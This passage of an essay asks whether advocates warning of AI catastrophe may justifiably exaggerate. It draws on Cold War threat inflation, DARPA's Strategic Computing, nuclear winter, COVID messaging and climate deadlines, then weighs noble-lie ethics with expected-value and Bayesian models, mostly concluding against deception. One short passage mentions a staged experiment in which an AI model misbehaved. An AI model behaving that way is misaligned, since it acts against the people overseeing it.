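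## What happened when earlier campaigns overstated a danger?

Experiments on persuasion rarely follow people for more than a few months, but an exaggeration can go undiscovered for decades, so history provides better evidence of the long-term harm. For five campaigns since the Second World War, enough evidence survives to compare what campaigners said in public with what they believed.

Five cases can show that an exaggerated warning can win a policy, but not how often this happens. People remember the alarms that failed, and historians usually learn that an exaggeration was deliberate only because somebody confessed, so the record leaves out campaigners who exaggerated, got what they wanted and kept quiet about it.

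### "Clearer than truth"

Early in 1947 Britain told the United States that it could no longer afford to support the governments of Greece, which was fighting communist guerrillas, and Turkey. President Harry Truman wanted Congress to pay instead. *Sword and Shield* recounts that Dean Acheson, then the second most senior official in the State Department, warned congressional leaders that communism would spread from the two countries to Iran, India and Africa like rot through a barrel of apples. Senator Arthur Vandenberg reportedly told Truman that he would have to "scare the hell out of the country" (Zakaria, 2019, *The New China Scare*).

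Truman took the advice. In March he told Congress that America must support free peoples everywhere against subjugation, and Congress voted $400 million for Greece and Turkey within about two months.

The argument then committed Truman to more than he wanted. Members of Congress asked why he was not sending more aid to the Chinese nationalists, who were also fighting communists. Acheson could only answer that each situation had to be judged on its own facts, according to *Immaculate Deception*, a critical account of the speech. That was a sensible policy, but it was not the one Truman had announced. When the communists won in 1949, Republicans attacked him for "losing" China. These problems arose without anyone discovering a deception, because the audience had taken the argument literally.

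A cable from March 1948 looks more like deliberate deception. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in occupied Germany, warned Washington that war might come "with dramatic suddenness". According to the History News Network, he later explained that the army was struggling to bring back the draft and had asked him for a strong message to use in congressional testimony. The editor of his papers wrote that Clay did not think Soviet strategy had changed. Congress restored the draft that June, though historians disagree about how much the war scare mattered.

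In his 1969 memoir, Acheson wrote that if officials had made their points "clearer than truth", they had only done what most educators do. He was defending NSC-68, a secret 1950 report that called for a huge military build-up, not the 1947 speech to which Zakaria applies the remark (Cardwell, *NSC 68 and the Problem of Origins*, 2011; Council on Foreign Relations, *TWE Remembers*). The report described a struggle between freedom and slavery, and warned that disaster might come in 1954 if America did not change course.

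Acheson defended the bluntness of NSC-68 by saying that a public official is not writing a doctoral thesis. He guessed that the average American spent at most ten minutes a day on foreign affairs, so officials had to be blunt and leave out qualifications. This is a reasonable case for simplifying when addressing the public, but the public could not read NSC-68 until 1975. It was read by officials whose jobs required them to give it more time, and Acheson wrote that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of top government.

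Paul Nitze, who led the drafting of NSC-68, seems to have believed in the threat. His internal memos in early 1950 described a Soviet leadership increasingly willing to take risks, though not one planning a surprise attack. But he misled his readers about the cost. The chapter *NSC-68* in a biography of Nitze, *America's Cold Warrior*, quotes him admitting in 1953 that his team had settled on about $50 billion a year and left the figure out because other departments would never have agreed to it. Inside the government, the Soviet experts George Kennan and Charles Bohlen disputed the alarming view of Soviet aims. According to *ISSA Proceedings 1998*, they thought Stalin did not want war but would expand wherever he met weakness.

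The report's rhetoric did not win the argument by itself. Truman wanted to restrain defence spending, and he responded to the report by asking what it would cost. Officials adopted its plan only after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. "Korea saved us," Acheson said later. Truman had proposed a defence budget of $13 billion for the next fiscal year, but the country spent $58 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*.

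Some historians also blame the administration's language for helping Senator Joseph McCarthy, who claimed in February 1950 that communists had infiltrated the State Department. Secretary of State Dean Acheson became one of his favourite targets. Truman's attorney general had been telling audiences that communists were everywhere, including in butcher shops. Anyone who believed him could reasonably ask why the government had not found more of them in its offices. But the speeches were only part of the cause, because Republicans had been accusing Democrats of communist sympathies for years.

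### Japan as the "arch-enemies"

One of Jessica Taylor's examples is the Fifth Generation project, which Japan's government launched in 1982 to build computers that could reason, using many processors in parallel. *The great race*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported at the time that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck had predicted in a 1983 book that the project's impact would rival that of the industrial revolution, and had urged America to respond. Feigenbaum told a congressional committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing".

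Other experts were unimpressed. When John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", visited the project, he asked who was working on common sense and was told that no one was. The project had about 40 young engineers, on loan from Japanese companies for three years.

Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted money for a large programme called Strategic Computing. He and his colleague Robert Kahn visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and heading in the wrong direction, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002). Cooper presented Japan as a threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later confessed, and he said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument.

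Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of knowingly using a flawed argument. Cooper borrowed its premise from Congress, which already believed it. In April 1983 a senior congressional aide had scolded him for seeming indifferent to "the Japanese threat" and told him to ask for more money. Cooper could have made a respectable case that the research was worth paying for even though Japan was behind, but he chose the argument that would persuade Congress.

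The case for Strategic Computing persuaded Congress, which approved the programme in December 1983. The programme spent about $1 billion over ten years. Congress also relaxed antitrust law for joint research, which helped a consortium of American computer companies that had formed to compete with Japan. At a conference in 1985, one participant said Strategic Computing was already a success because "we've got the money."

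DARPA had also promised the armed forces and Congress specific machines, including a vehicle that could drive itself cross-country at up to 60 km/h. Its software would have to apply about 7,000 rules a second, when existing programs managed 50 to 100. Frederick Brooks, who had led the development of IBM's most important operating system, worried about "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

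He was right about the vehicle, which managed little more than walking pace off-road before DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s. The programme produced useful computer hardware and a planning tool that helped the army move supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. But it did not produce machine intelligence, and neither did Japan. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a June 1992 New York Times report that Japan, having spent $400 million, was offering to give the software away. The report also said that some American computer scientists privately admitted that colleagues had overstated the Japanese threat to win government funding.

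By then the money was spent and Cooper had long since left DARPA, so exposure did him little harm, but other people suffered. Roland found that computer scientists in 1983 had regarded the exaggerated promises as DARPA's problem and had not worried that failure might damage the whole field. In the late 1980s DARPA sharply cut its support for AI, including for researchers who had promised nothing. The collapse of the market for specialised AI computers also contributed to that "AI winter", so the salesmanship was not the only cause.

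### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a paper in *Science* about the smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war. They calculated that smoke from a large war could block most sunlight and lower land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C, even in summer. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds or oceans, and they acknowledged that the sea would soften the cooling near coasts.

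Sagan described the findings in *Parade*, a magazine that came with millions of Sunday newspapers, nearly two months before the journal published them. He also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that as few as 500 to 2,000 warheads might trigger the effect, which was a bold claim for such a simple model.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which people began to call "nuclear autumn". They gave the original apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low" probability, although they still expected a nuclear war to ruin harvests and cause famine. Sagan's team reduced its estimates in 1990. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues ran a modern climate model and found that a full-scale war could cool the planet by 7 to 8°C for years. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

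Sagan presented an early calculation as a firmer guide to policy than it was, but he seems to have done so sincerely, and there is no good evidence that he doubted the 1983 result. The warning may have done some good. Mikhail Gorbachev said years later that the scientists' models had been a great stimulus for him to seek disarmament, though he had many other reasons, including the cost of the arms race.

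Sagan issued another warning in January 1991, when Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells. He said on television that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia, and compared the possible effect to that of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which caused a "year without a summer" in parts of Europe and North America. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and cooled the Persian Gulf by several degrees, but little of it reached the upper atmosphere, and Asia's harvests were unharmed. Sagan listed the forecast among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

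Sceptics still cite Sagan's failed forecast about the Kuwait oil fires to dismiss nuclear winter. The fires were evidence about one step in the theory, in which sunlight heats black smoke and lifts it into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The oil smoke did not rise that way, but smoke from Canadian forest fires did in 2017, climbing from about 12 km to 23 km within two months. The failed forecast was a good reason to trust Sagan's public predictions a little less, but it didn't justify abandoning research on the smoke.

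### Masks and herd immunity

During the COVID-19 pandemic, critics accused American officials of not being fully truthful about masks. On 29 February 2020 the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, wrote on Twitter that people should stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" for the general public, and that health workers needed them. A week later Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said on *60 Minutes* that there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". In April the government began recommending cloth face coverings.

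Fauci did not hide that shortages were a motive for the early advice against masks, though many people now describe that advice as a noble lie told to protect hospital supplies. He mentioned shortages on *60 Minutes*, and in June 2020 he said that health officials had been worried about them. He said he changed his mind because supplies improved, cloth masks turned out to help, and scientists learned how often people without symptoms spread the virus.

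His emails support him. In February 2020 he privately advised a former health secretary not to wear a mask on a trip, saying that drugstore masks did little to keep out the virus. If he had secretly believed that masks worked, he would have told her to take one. The advice was still overconfident, because a lack of strong evidence that masks help doesn't show that they don't.

Fauci's figures for herd immunity are a different matter. Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that an infection can no longer spread widely. In the simplest model, if each infected person would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity, the share who must be immune is

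1 − 1/R₀

The herd immunity threshold is 60% if R₀ is 2.5, 75% if it is 4, and 90% if it is 10. Nobody knew R₀ precisely, and the formula behind these figures also assumes that immunity lasts and prevents people from passing on the virus.

During 2020, Fauci's public estimate of the herd immunity threshold rose from 60–70% to 70–75%, and then to as much as 85%. In December he told Donald McNeil of the New York Times that he had raised it partly because of new science and partly because of his sense of what the country was ready to hear. When polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, he had said 70 to 75%. When the polls improved, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit." He believed the true figure was between 70% and 90%, but would not say 90% because it might discourage people.

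The later figures were all within the range he believed, so he wasn't lying. But he chose among them partly for their effect, while his audience assumed he was choosing only by the evidence. He could have said "Somewhere between 70% and 90%, and we don't know", which would have been honest and easy to understand.

Nobody can tell whether the lower figures persuaded anyone to get vaccinated. The admission did visible harm within days, when Senator Marco Rubio accused Fauci of distorting the herd immunity figures and of having lied about masks. The mask advice looks like an honest mistake, but the herd immunity interview made it easier to present as part of a pattern of deception.

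In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists fell from 40% in November 2020 to 29% in December 2021. During that year Americans also argued about school closures, vaccine mandates and the origin of the virus, and confidence fell more among Republicans, whose leaders were attacking Fauci. Pew's figures can't show how much of the fall, if any, was due to what Fauci told McNeil.

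### Climate deadlines

In 2021, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University published an analysis of 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The predicted dates had already passed for 48 of them, or 61%. The typical forecaster put the catastrophe about 20 years ahead, whichever decade they were writing in. Fischbeck compared the failed forecasts to the story of the boy who cried wolf, because people who notice many of them may ignore the next one.

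That is plausible, but Rode and Fischbeck counted forecasts and did not survey the people who heard them. Their collection also isn't representative of climate science in general, because they were looking for apocalyptic predictions. Few people remember the projections that proved accurate. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature that scientists had published between 1970 and 2007. After accounting for differences between expected and actual emissions, they found that 14 were consistent with what happened.

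Some famous climate dates were deadlines for action, not predictions of catastrophe. In 2018 the UN's climate panel reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. Newspapers and campaigners turned this into "12 years to save the planet". A reader could easily expect disaster in 2030 and feel cheated when it doesn't arrive. Campaigners who knew the difference and still repeated the slogan were overselling, though the panel itself had not overstated anything.

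Critics of climate scientists often quote Stephen Schneider, who had helped revise the nuclear winter estimates, as proof that such exaggeration is deliberate. He told *Discover* magazine in 1989 that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, with all its doubts, but are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disaster. To win public support, he said, they need media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he continued, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest.

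Many people who quote the passage leave out Schneider's next sentence, "I hope that means being both." Without it, he seems to be recommending dishonesty rather than describing a dilemma. Critics who knowingly omit it are using the same selective emphasis they accuse him of.

The ending only partly vindicates Schneider. He did describe playing down doubts as something publicity requires, and a scientist who hopes to be both honest and effective still has to decide what to do when the two conflict. He later gave more practical advice, which was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to publish longer accounts for anyone who wants the details.

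### Are AI advocates crying wolf?

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The curve, like the one in AI 2027, fitted past data well. On the predicted date, researchers met in Vienna to celebrate the forecast's failure. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* reports that the conference discussed whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it or make matters worse, and that many people were thinking about AI.

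Some people are already tired of such warnings. The Indian Express's *AI can kill humanity in a decade* responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation by telling AI to "get in line" behind nuclear weapons and rising seas. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times essay, places Coxon at the end of a series of alarms, including those about the climate, COVID and falling birth rates.

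The accusation of crying wolf can mean either that people panic about every new technology or that AI advocates have already made predictions that failed. In early 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, examined both claims.

She began with an investor's claim that people once thought trains and electricity would end the world. She found Victorian doctors who feared that railway travel caused madness, and New Yorkers angry about deadly overhead wires, but nobody credible who expected either technology to destroy humanity. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, opened in 2008, a few members of the public feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists agreed that it was safe. Many leading experts fear that AI could cause human extinction, but this was not true of the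 technology in any of her examples.

She did not look at nuclear winter or overpopulation, where eminent scientists predicted global disaster and then had to revise their forecasts or were proved wrong. Those cases would have been better tests of whether experts can be wrong together.

To check the other accusation, she asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had proved false. Nobody sent one that met her standard, but fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and she admitted that most of her followers agreed with her. She did find proposals for strict rules on AI models no more powerful than some that companies had already released without disaster. Proposing rules as a precaution is different from predicting that a model will kill everyone, but the public may not notice the difference when both come from the same organisation.

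Readers of the essay gave a more awkward example. An AI researcher complained that a popular social media account had publicised his team's experiment as a clear warning sign that everyone might soon be dead. The account hadn't mentioned that the researchers had set up the situation in which the model misbehaved. Another reader thought the summary was fair, since the account had quoted the researcher almost word for word. But the omission mattered, because people who knew about the set-up would probably be much less alarmed.

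In a 2023 post on the same forum, one writer feared that warnings about dangerous AI had been "too successful too soon". The writer thought such AI was probably more than ten years away, and that by 2028 politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue might look silly, just as the real danger was approaching. The writer advised advocates to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive. One commenter replied that AI would be so impressive by 2033 that nobody would think the early warnings foolish, and the writer conceded that this was plausible or even likely.

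So far the commenter looks right. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls disbelieving people he met a decade ago who expected AI to wipe out humanity. He now says their ideas are no longer remotely fringe. Ten years without a catastrophe did not discredit those ideas, because AI kept improving.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier disasters that were supposed to destroy civilisation, and argues that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply. The first popular prediction of this kind appeared after the First World War, when writers across the West warned that new weapons would end civilisation. The essay adds that each prediction still has to be judged on its own reasoning.

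Writers in the 1920s and 1930s who predicted the end of civilisation were wrong about that, but they were right that weapons would become far more destructive, and some foresaw the bombing of cities. Anyone who had dismissed them because earlier prophecies had failed would have missed these accurate warnings.

A false alarm is much stronger evidence about whoever raised it and the method they used than about a different danger described by different people for different reasons. A real danger can also follow false alarms, as it does in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. A record of failed extinction forecasts is also less informative than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

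Advocates can abuse these replies by never naming a date that could prove them wrong. The 2025 essay avoided this by setting a deadline for its own side. It said that if AI capable of taking power from humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf. One reader of the essay, who put the chance of doom at about 90%, thought hedged language would never produce urgent action and said he would accept the damage to his reputation if he was wrong. But after Strategic Computing, much of the damage fell on researchers who had never made the promises.

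## Can the stakes justify a flawed argument?

A campaigner who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone can accept all of this history and still reply that survival matters far more than keeping a good reputation. This consequentialist argument, which judges an action only by its results, is stronger than critics of exaggeration usually admit.

Suppose the campaigner is right that the danger is real and close. Most people cannot check the technical reasons for thinking so. A senator is unlikely to know whether time horizons will grow exponentially or faster, and will vote on simpler grounds whatever the campaigner does. If the campaigner offers only the honest argument, with its ranges and caveats, the senator will hear it alongside a confident speech from somebody who calls the danger a hoax. The other side will exaggerate even if the campaigner doesn't. If the campaigner then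 loses the vote, people may die, including the senator the campaigner refused to mislead.

### Noble lies and secret morality

Philosophers have long defended similar reasoning. In the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Plato compares a useful falsehood to medicine. If a friend has gone mad, for example, one may lie to stop him from doing something terrible. Socrates also proposes a "noble lie" for his ideal city. Its founders will tell the citizens that they are siblings because they all grew inside the earth, and that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen.

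Plato's defence of the "noble lie" does not cover a campaigner who misleads a senator. He allows only rulers to lie for the city's good, just as only doctors should handle medicine. He thinks a private citizen who lies to the rulers does at least as much wrong as a patient who deceives a doctor.

Barney (2022), in *The Ethics and Politics of the 'Noble Lie'*, points out that Socrates wants to persuade the rulers of the noble lie first. Its main command is that they must demote their own unfit children and promote gifted children from the lower classes, so it was not mainly a trick to make the masses obey, either. Plato's speakers doubt that the first generation would believe the lie, but they hope that later generations will. An advocate who expects superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long.

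The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian (a consequentialist who counts everyone's happiness equally), came closer to what the advocate needs. In a passage from one of his books, reprinted in *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he considered cases in which breaking a good rule would help if it didn't also weaken other people's respect for the rule. That harm disappears if nobody finds out, so he concluded that it may be right to do in secret "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world". He saw that this conclusion could itself weaken the rules if many people believed it, so he added that utilitarians should keep it fairly quiet.

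The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, who made simple rules for people they considered not intelligent enough for the truth. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). In an interview with Joe Walker, published on Bet On It as *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer agreed that the governors' attitude was objectionable, but said that secret morality doesn't depend on it, because a person can have good reasons to hide a justified breach of a rule from people they regard as equals.

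Singer's example was charity. He thinks comfortable people should give away far more than 10% of their income, but that it would be right to recommend 10% in public if demanding more would put off so many people that the poor ended up with less. The economist Bryan Caplan had suspected him of something like this in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, published on Bet On It. But Singer said he would give his full view to anyone who questioned the figure. An advocate who treated sceptics this way would start with a simple argument and admit its weaknesses when asked, which is much closer to simplifying than to knowingly using a flawed argument.

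Walker also asked Singer for an example of a noble lie that had worked. Singer was sure that some had, but he could not name one offhand. He thought instead of the invasion of Iraq, because he believed that some American officials knew Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction but hoped to create a democracy there. Walker suggested that successful lies may stay hidden. If so, nobody knows how often they succeed.

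In *Why Leaders Lie*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer names a lie he considers justified. In 1941 a German submarine fired on the *Greer*, an American destroyer. President Franklin Roosevelt told the public that the submarine had fired first and without warning. He left out that the *Greer* had been tracking it for hours and reporting its position to a British plane, which had dropped depth charges. Mearsheimer thinks Roosevelt was right to mislead the public, because Germany seemed about to conquer Europe and Roosevelt was trying to bring America into the war.

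The navy gave the Senate a fuller account the following month, which did Roosevelt little harm. This supports the view that people forgive deception in a good cause. But it is hard to say how much the deception achieved. Roosevelt used the incident to justify more aggressive naval patrols, though America entered the war only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December and Germany declared war.

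In History News Network's *When Do Leaders Fearmonger?*, Mearsheimer explains why leaders exaggerate threats. Some think the public is too ignorant, foolish or timid to respond to plain evidence. Others face a political system so slow that only a frightened public can force it to act, and many AI advocates would say the same about Congress. Fear of exposure rarely stops these leaders, because they expect to be right about the threat and expect people to excuse a lie that turned out well.

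Mearsheimer does not generally recommend such lies. He regards lies that leaders tell their own citizens as the most dangerous kind of international lie, and the most likely to backfire. Success would also do less to excuse an AI advocate than a wartime president, because everyone can see a military victory. If advocates persuade governments to stop the development of superintelligence, no catastrophe will happen, and sceptics will say that none would have happened anyway.

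### The case as an inequality

Consequentialists can compare the expected benefit of a flawed argument with its expected cost. Using one pays if

d × [p·g − (1 − p)·h] > e × L

Here d is how much more likely the audience is to act than if it had heard the best honest argument, and p is the chance that the conclusion is true. Acting does good g if the conclusion is true and harm h if it is false. The chance of exposure is e, and L is the loss from exposure. The part in square brackets is the expected value of getting the audience to act, whether by honest or dishonest means.

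With the invented values d = 0.05, p = 0.7, g = 100, h = 60 and L = 10, the bracket is 70 − 18 = 52 and the expected benefit is 0.05 × 52 = 2.6. The expected loss equals this benefit when the chance of exposure is 26%. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is 3.0 and the advocate should be honest. If it is 20%, the expected loss is 2.0 and using the flawed argument has a net expected benefit.

L rises with g, because exposure loses the advocate an audience for future warnings, which matter more when more is at stake. An advocate will object that 100 is far too low a value for the survival of humanity, and that with g at a million, the benefit would dwarf a loss of 10. But with g that high, L would be more than 10. Suppose that L is always a tenth of g and the other invented numbers stay the same.

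| Good done if the conclusion is true (g) | Loss if exposed (L) | Expected benefit | Expected loss at 30% exposure | Expected loss at 40% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 34.1 | 30 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 349.1 | 300 | 400 |

Raising the stakes helps the advocate at first, because it makes the harm of 60 relatively unimportant. At a 30% chance of exposure, the flawed argument fails when g is 100 but pays when g is 1,000. After that, multiplying g by ten multiplies both sides by almost exactly ten. If h is small enough to ignore and L is a fixed fraction c of g, the condition becomes

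d·p·g > e·c·g, or simply d·p > e·c

With these numbers, the flawed argument is worth using only if the chance of exposure is below 35%. Because g cancels out, this threshold is the same whether a thousand lives are at stake or eight billion. Someone who defends the tactic by pointing to the risk of extinction has not yet given a reason to think it will work. They also need to show that the flawed argument persuades people much better than an honest one, and that exposure is unlikely or would do little damage.

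Experiments on persuasion give some reason to doubt that the stakes can justify a flawed argument, because most of the effect of a single conversation wears off within months, while a recording of the false claim lasts much longer.

The harm of acting on a false conclusion may not be small either, as in Iraq, where the result was a war. An advocate who falsely tells a government that a rival is about to build superintelligence could persuade it to abandon safety precautions to win the race. If h were above about 233 in the original example, the bracket would be negative, and persuading people would do more harm than good even if nobody discovered the deception.

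### What a reputation for overselling does

Advocates can lose credibility even if nobody catches them in a particular lie. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is near. The sceptic also believes that advocates would make the case for it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, hearing them make the case should raise the sceptic's estimate to

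(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

Now suppose the sceptic learns that many advocates think the stakes justify overselling, and concludes that they would make the case 60% of the time even if it were false. The same speech now raises the estimate only to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25%

Five advocates with this reputation, each reaching their view independently, would move the sceptic as far as one advocate with the better reputation. In practice, it may take more than five, because advocates often read the same reports and talk to one another. If the sceptic thought that advocates would make the case whether or not it was true, hearing it would not change the sceptic's view.

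Real sceptics don't calculate like this. The persuasion experiments found that many listeners fail to notice false claims, so some sceptics would be persuaded anyway. Others might stop listening, which would be worse for the advocates than a rise of five points. But the example shows why Sidgwick wanted to keep his conclusion quiet. Advocates who publicly defend overselling give sceptics a reason to discount what they say, even if they have never oversold anything.

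### The advocate may be wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, is one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence will cause human extinction. But his *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) gives a consequentialist reason to distrust calculations that would justify deceiving people about the danger.

Yudkowsky thinks humans run on "corrupted hardware". Our ancestors often seized power sincerely believing that they were helping the tribe, and then used it to benefit themselves. A person's feeling that cheating to gain power would be best for everyone is therefore weak evidence that it would be. He recommends a rule that sounds paradoxical: the tribe does best if nobody cheats to gain power, even to help the tribe. He still regards this as consequentialism, applied to ways of thinking instead of individual acts. He would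 not impose the rule on an AI whose judgement was reliable.

His examples were seizing power, murder and robbing banks, so it isn't obvious that the rule covers exaggeration. But an advocate who persuades people can gain money, status and influence, and such rewards distort judgement. The United States Studies Centre's *What Lies Beneath* makes a similar criticism of Mearsheimer, who assumes that leaders deceive the public for the country's sake. Officials in George W. Bush's administration may have thought that exaggerating the Iraqi threat was necessary, but they also knew from the 2002 elections that looking tough on security won votes.

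Yudkowsky acknowledges that creatures with the opposite bias, who exaggerated the harm their self-interested acts did to others, would need the opposite rule. Some advocates probably have this bias and are too timid to say how worried they are. But they can correct for it by stating their real views more boldly, so they don't need permission to deceive.

Slight overconfidence can reverse the calculation's result. In the original example, with a 20% chance of exposure, the flawed argument is worth using if p is 0.7. If p is really 0.6, the expected benefit falls from 2.6 to 1.8, less than the expected loss of 2.0. If p is below 0.375, persuading people does harm on average even without exposure. In the 2023 debate project, well-informed people's estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than 100, so an advocate can easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

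An honest argument for a false conclusion can also do harm, but listeners who know an advocate's real reasons have a chance to find the mistake. Titotal, for example, could find the error in AI 2027's research speed-up because the team had published its code. Advocates who hide an argument's weak points make it harder for anyone to tell them that their p is too high.

Leaders sometimes go further and silence the people who could correct them. According to Mearsheimer's article, leaders may stir up the public against experts they can't fool, until those experts fear for their careers. Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, admitted that his early support for the Iraq War reflected his profession's incentives to back wars to stay credible.

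If the evidence is strong, an honest argument will usually persuade people nearly as well as a flawed one. A flawed argument adds the most when the honest case is unconvincing, but then the advocate should be less sure of the conclusion. *Why US Leaders Deceive Their Own People*, the Cato Institute's review of Mearsheimer's book, notes that leaders who want a war likewise have a powerful incentive to inflate the threat when the evidence for it is weak.

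The exception is when the evidence is strong but secret, or too technical for the audience to follow. An advocate can then reasonably be confident and still struggle to persuade anyone honestly. But a senator who can't follow the evidence can ask an expert who can, and officials can arrange for someone they trust to see secret evidence. The advocate needs a flawed argument only if there is no time for this, or if nobody the senator trusts would agree with the advocate.

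### Honest allies share the cost

Advocates who consider only their own careers will underestimate L. The benefit g includes what everyone gains from a good policy, so L must include what everyone loses from exposure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the advocate loses 10 from exposure and each of nine allied organisations loses 2, for a total of 28. At a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 5.6, more than twice the benefit of 2.6.

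The chance of exposure also grows with the number of advocates who use the tactic, even if each one's own risk is small. If 20 advocates each independently run a 5% risk of being caught, the chance that the public catches at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The advocates who decide to use a flawed argument are the ones most likely to have misjudged the risk. Suppose 100 advocates each privately judge whether a flawed argument is worth the risk, and 95 correctly conclude that it is not. The other five may use it, and all 100 will suffer if the public finds out.

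How much a deceptive advocate's allies would suffer depends on whom sceptics blame, and nobody seems to have measured that. If sceptics blamed only the person who deceived them, the allies would lose little. But the cuts in AI research funding after Strategic Computing suggest that innocent people can suffer badly, though the promises made by the programme's managers were only one cause of those cuts.

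### Rules or case-by-case judgement

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed a test for choosing actions in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He pretends that choosing an option would make everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it, then picks the option with the best consequences on that assumption.

A flawed argument does very badly on this test. If sceptics knew that an advocate would use flawed arguments whenever the stakes were high enough, they would discount the flawed argument, and d would shrink towards zero. They would also discount the advocate's good arguments.

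Sceptics don't really know this about the advocate. Christiano replies that people have many ways to form an accurate view of someone's character, including past dealings, reputation, body language and experience with similar people. Pretending that everyone knows is a simple way to account for all of these at once.

He also argues that a lower chance of getting caught is less of an advantage than it seems. Suppose Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of catching Bob when he behaves badly. If she catches him in the 5% case, she should draw a much stronger conclusion about him, perhaps ten times as strong, because she rarely gets to see how he behaves when he expects to get away with it. She also has to punish him more severely to deter him. In the inequality, L rises as e falls. A 50% chance of losing 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100 both have an expected loss of 5.

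That would remove most of the attraction of a well-hidden deception, but the factor of ten rests on a rough argument. Some deceivers also face few consequences, as Robert Cooper did after confessing how he had used the Japanese threat. Christiano claims only that the compensating effect is significant, and accepts that it could disappear in an extreme case where nobody could ever learn anything about the decision or the person making it.

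A commenter objected that a perfect utilitarian would include the effects on trust in the calculation, and that Christiano hadn't shown his rule was the best one for imperfect people. Christiano admitted his arguments weren't airtight. His rule also allows some lies. He wrote that he would probably lie if someone asked a question he didn't want to answer and refusing would reveal the answer. Six years later he still broadly endorsed the essay, but thought he had tried too hard to justify ordinary moral norms by their consequences alone.

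The philosopher Brad Hooker defends a stricter test in *Publicity in morality* (2010), a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Under this test, moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use to justify their conduct to others. A rule that lets advocates mislead people when the stakes are high enough fails this test, because the deception would stop working on anyone who had learned the rule.

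Sidgwick's defenders can answer that some acts are right only because they are secret. That might justify one person deceiving an audience once. This defence is much less useful to a political movement, which has to recruit volunteers, train speakers and agree on what to say. The movement would have to explain the secret rule to many people, and any of them might reveal it.

Even a consequentialist who would almost never lie may have reason to stop deciding case by case whether to lie. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* observes that people more easily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it only to protect their reputation. If so, an advocate known to weigh up each lie loses some trust even if they always decide to tell the truth.

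### When opponents use bad arguments

Scott Alexander's essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric ones, which work better for the good. Violence, emotional speeches and slick documentaries are symmetric. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least under ideal conditions, because people who are right can find better evidence. Alexander writes that anyone who relies on symmetric weapons can at best "win by coincidence".

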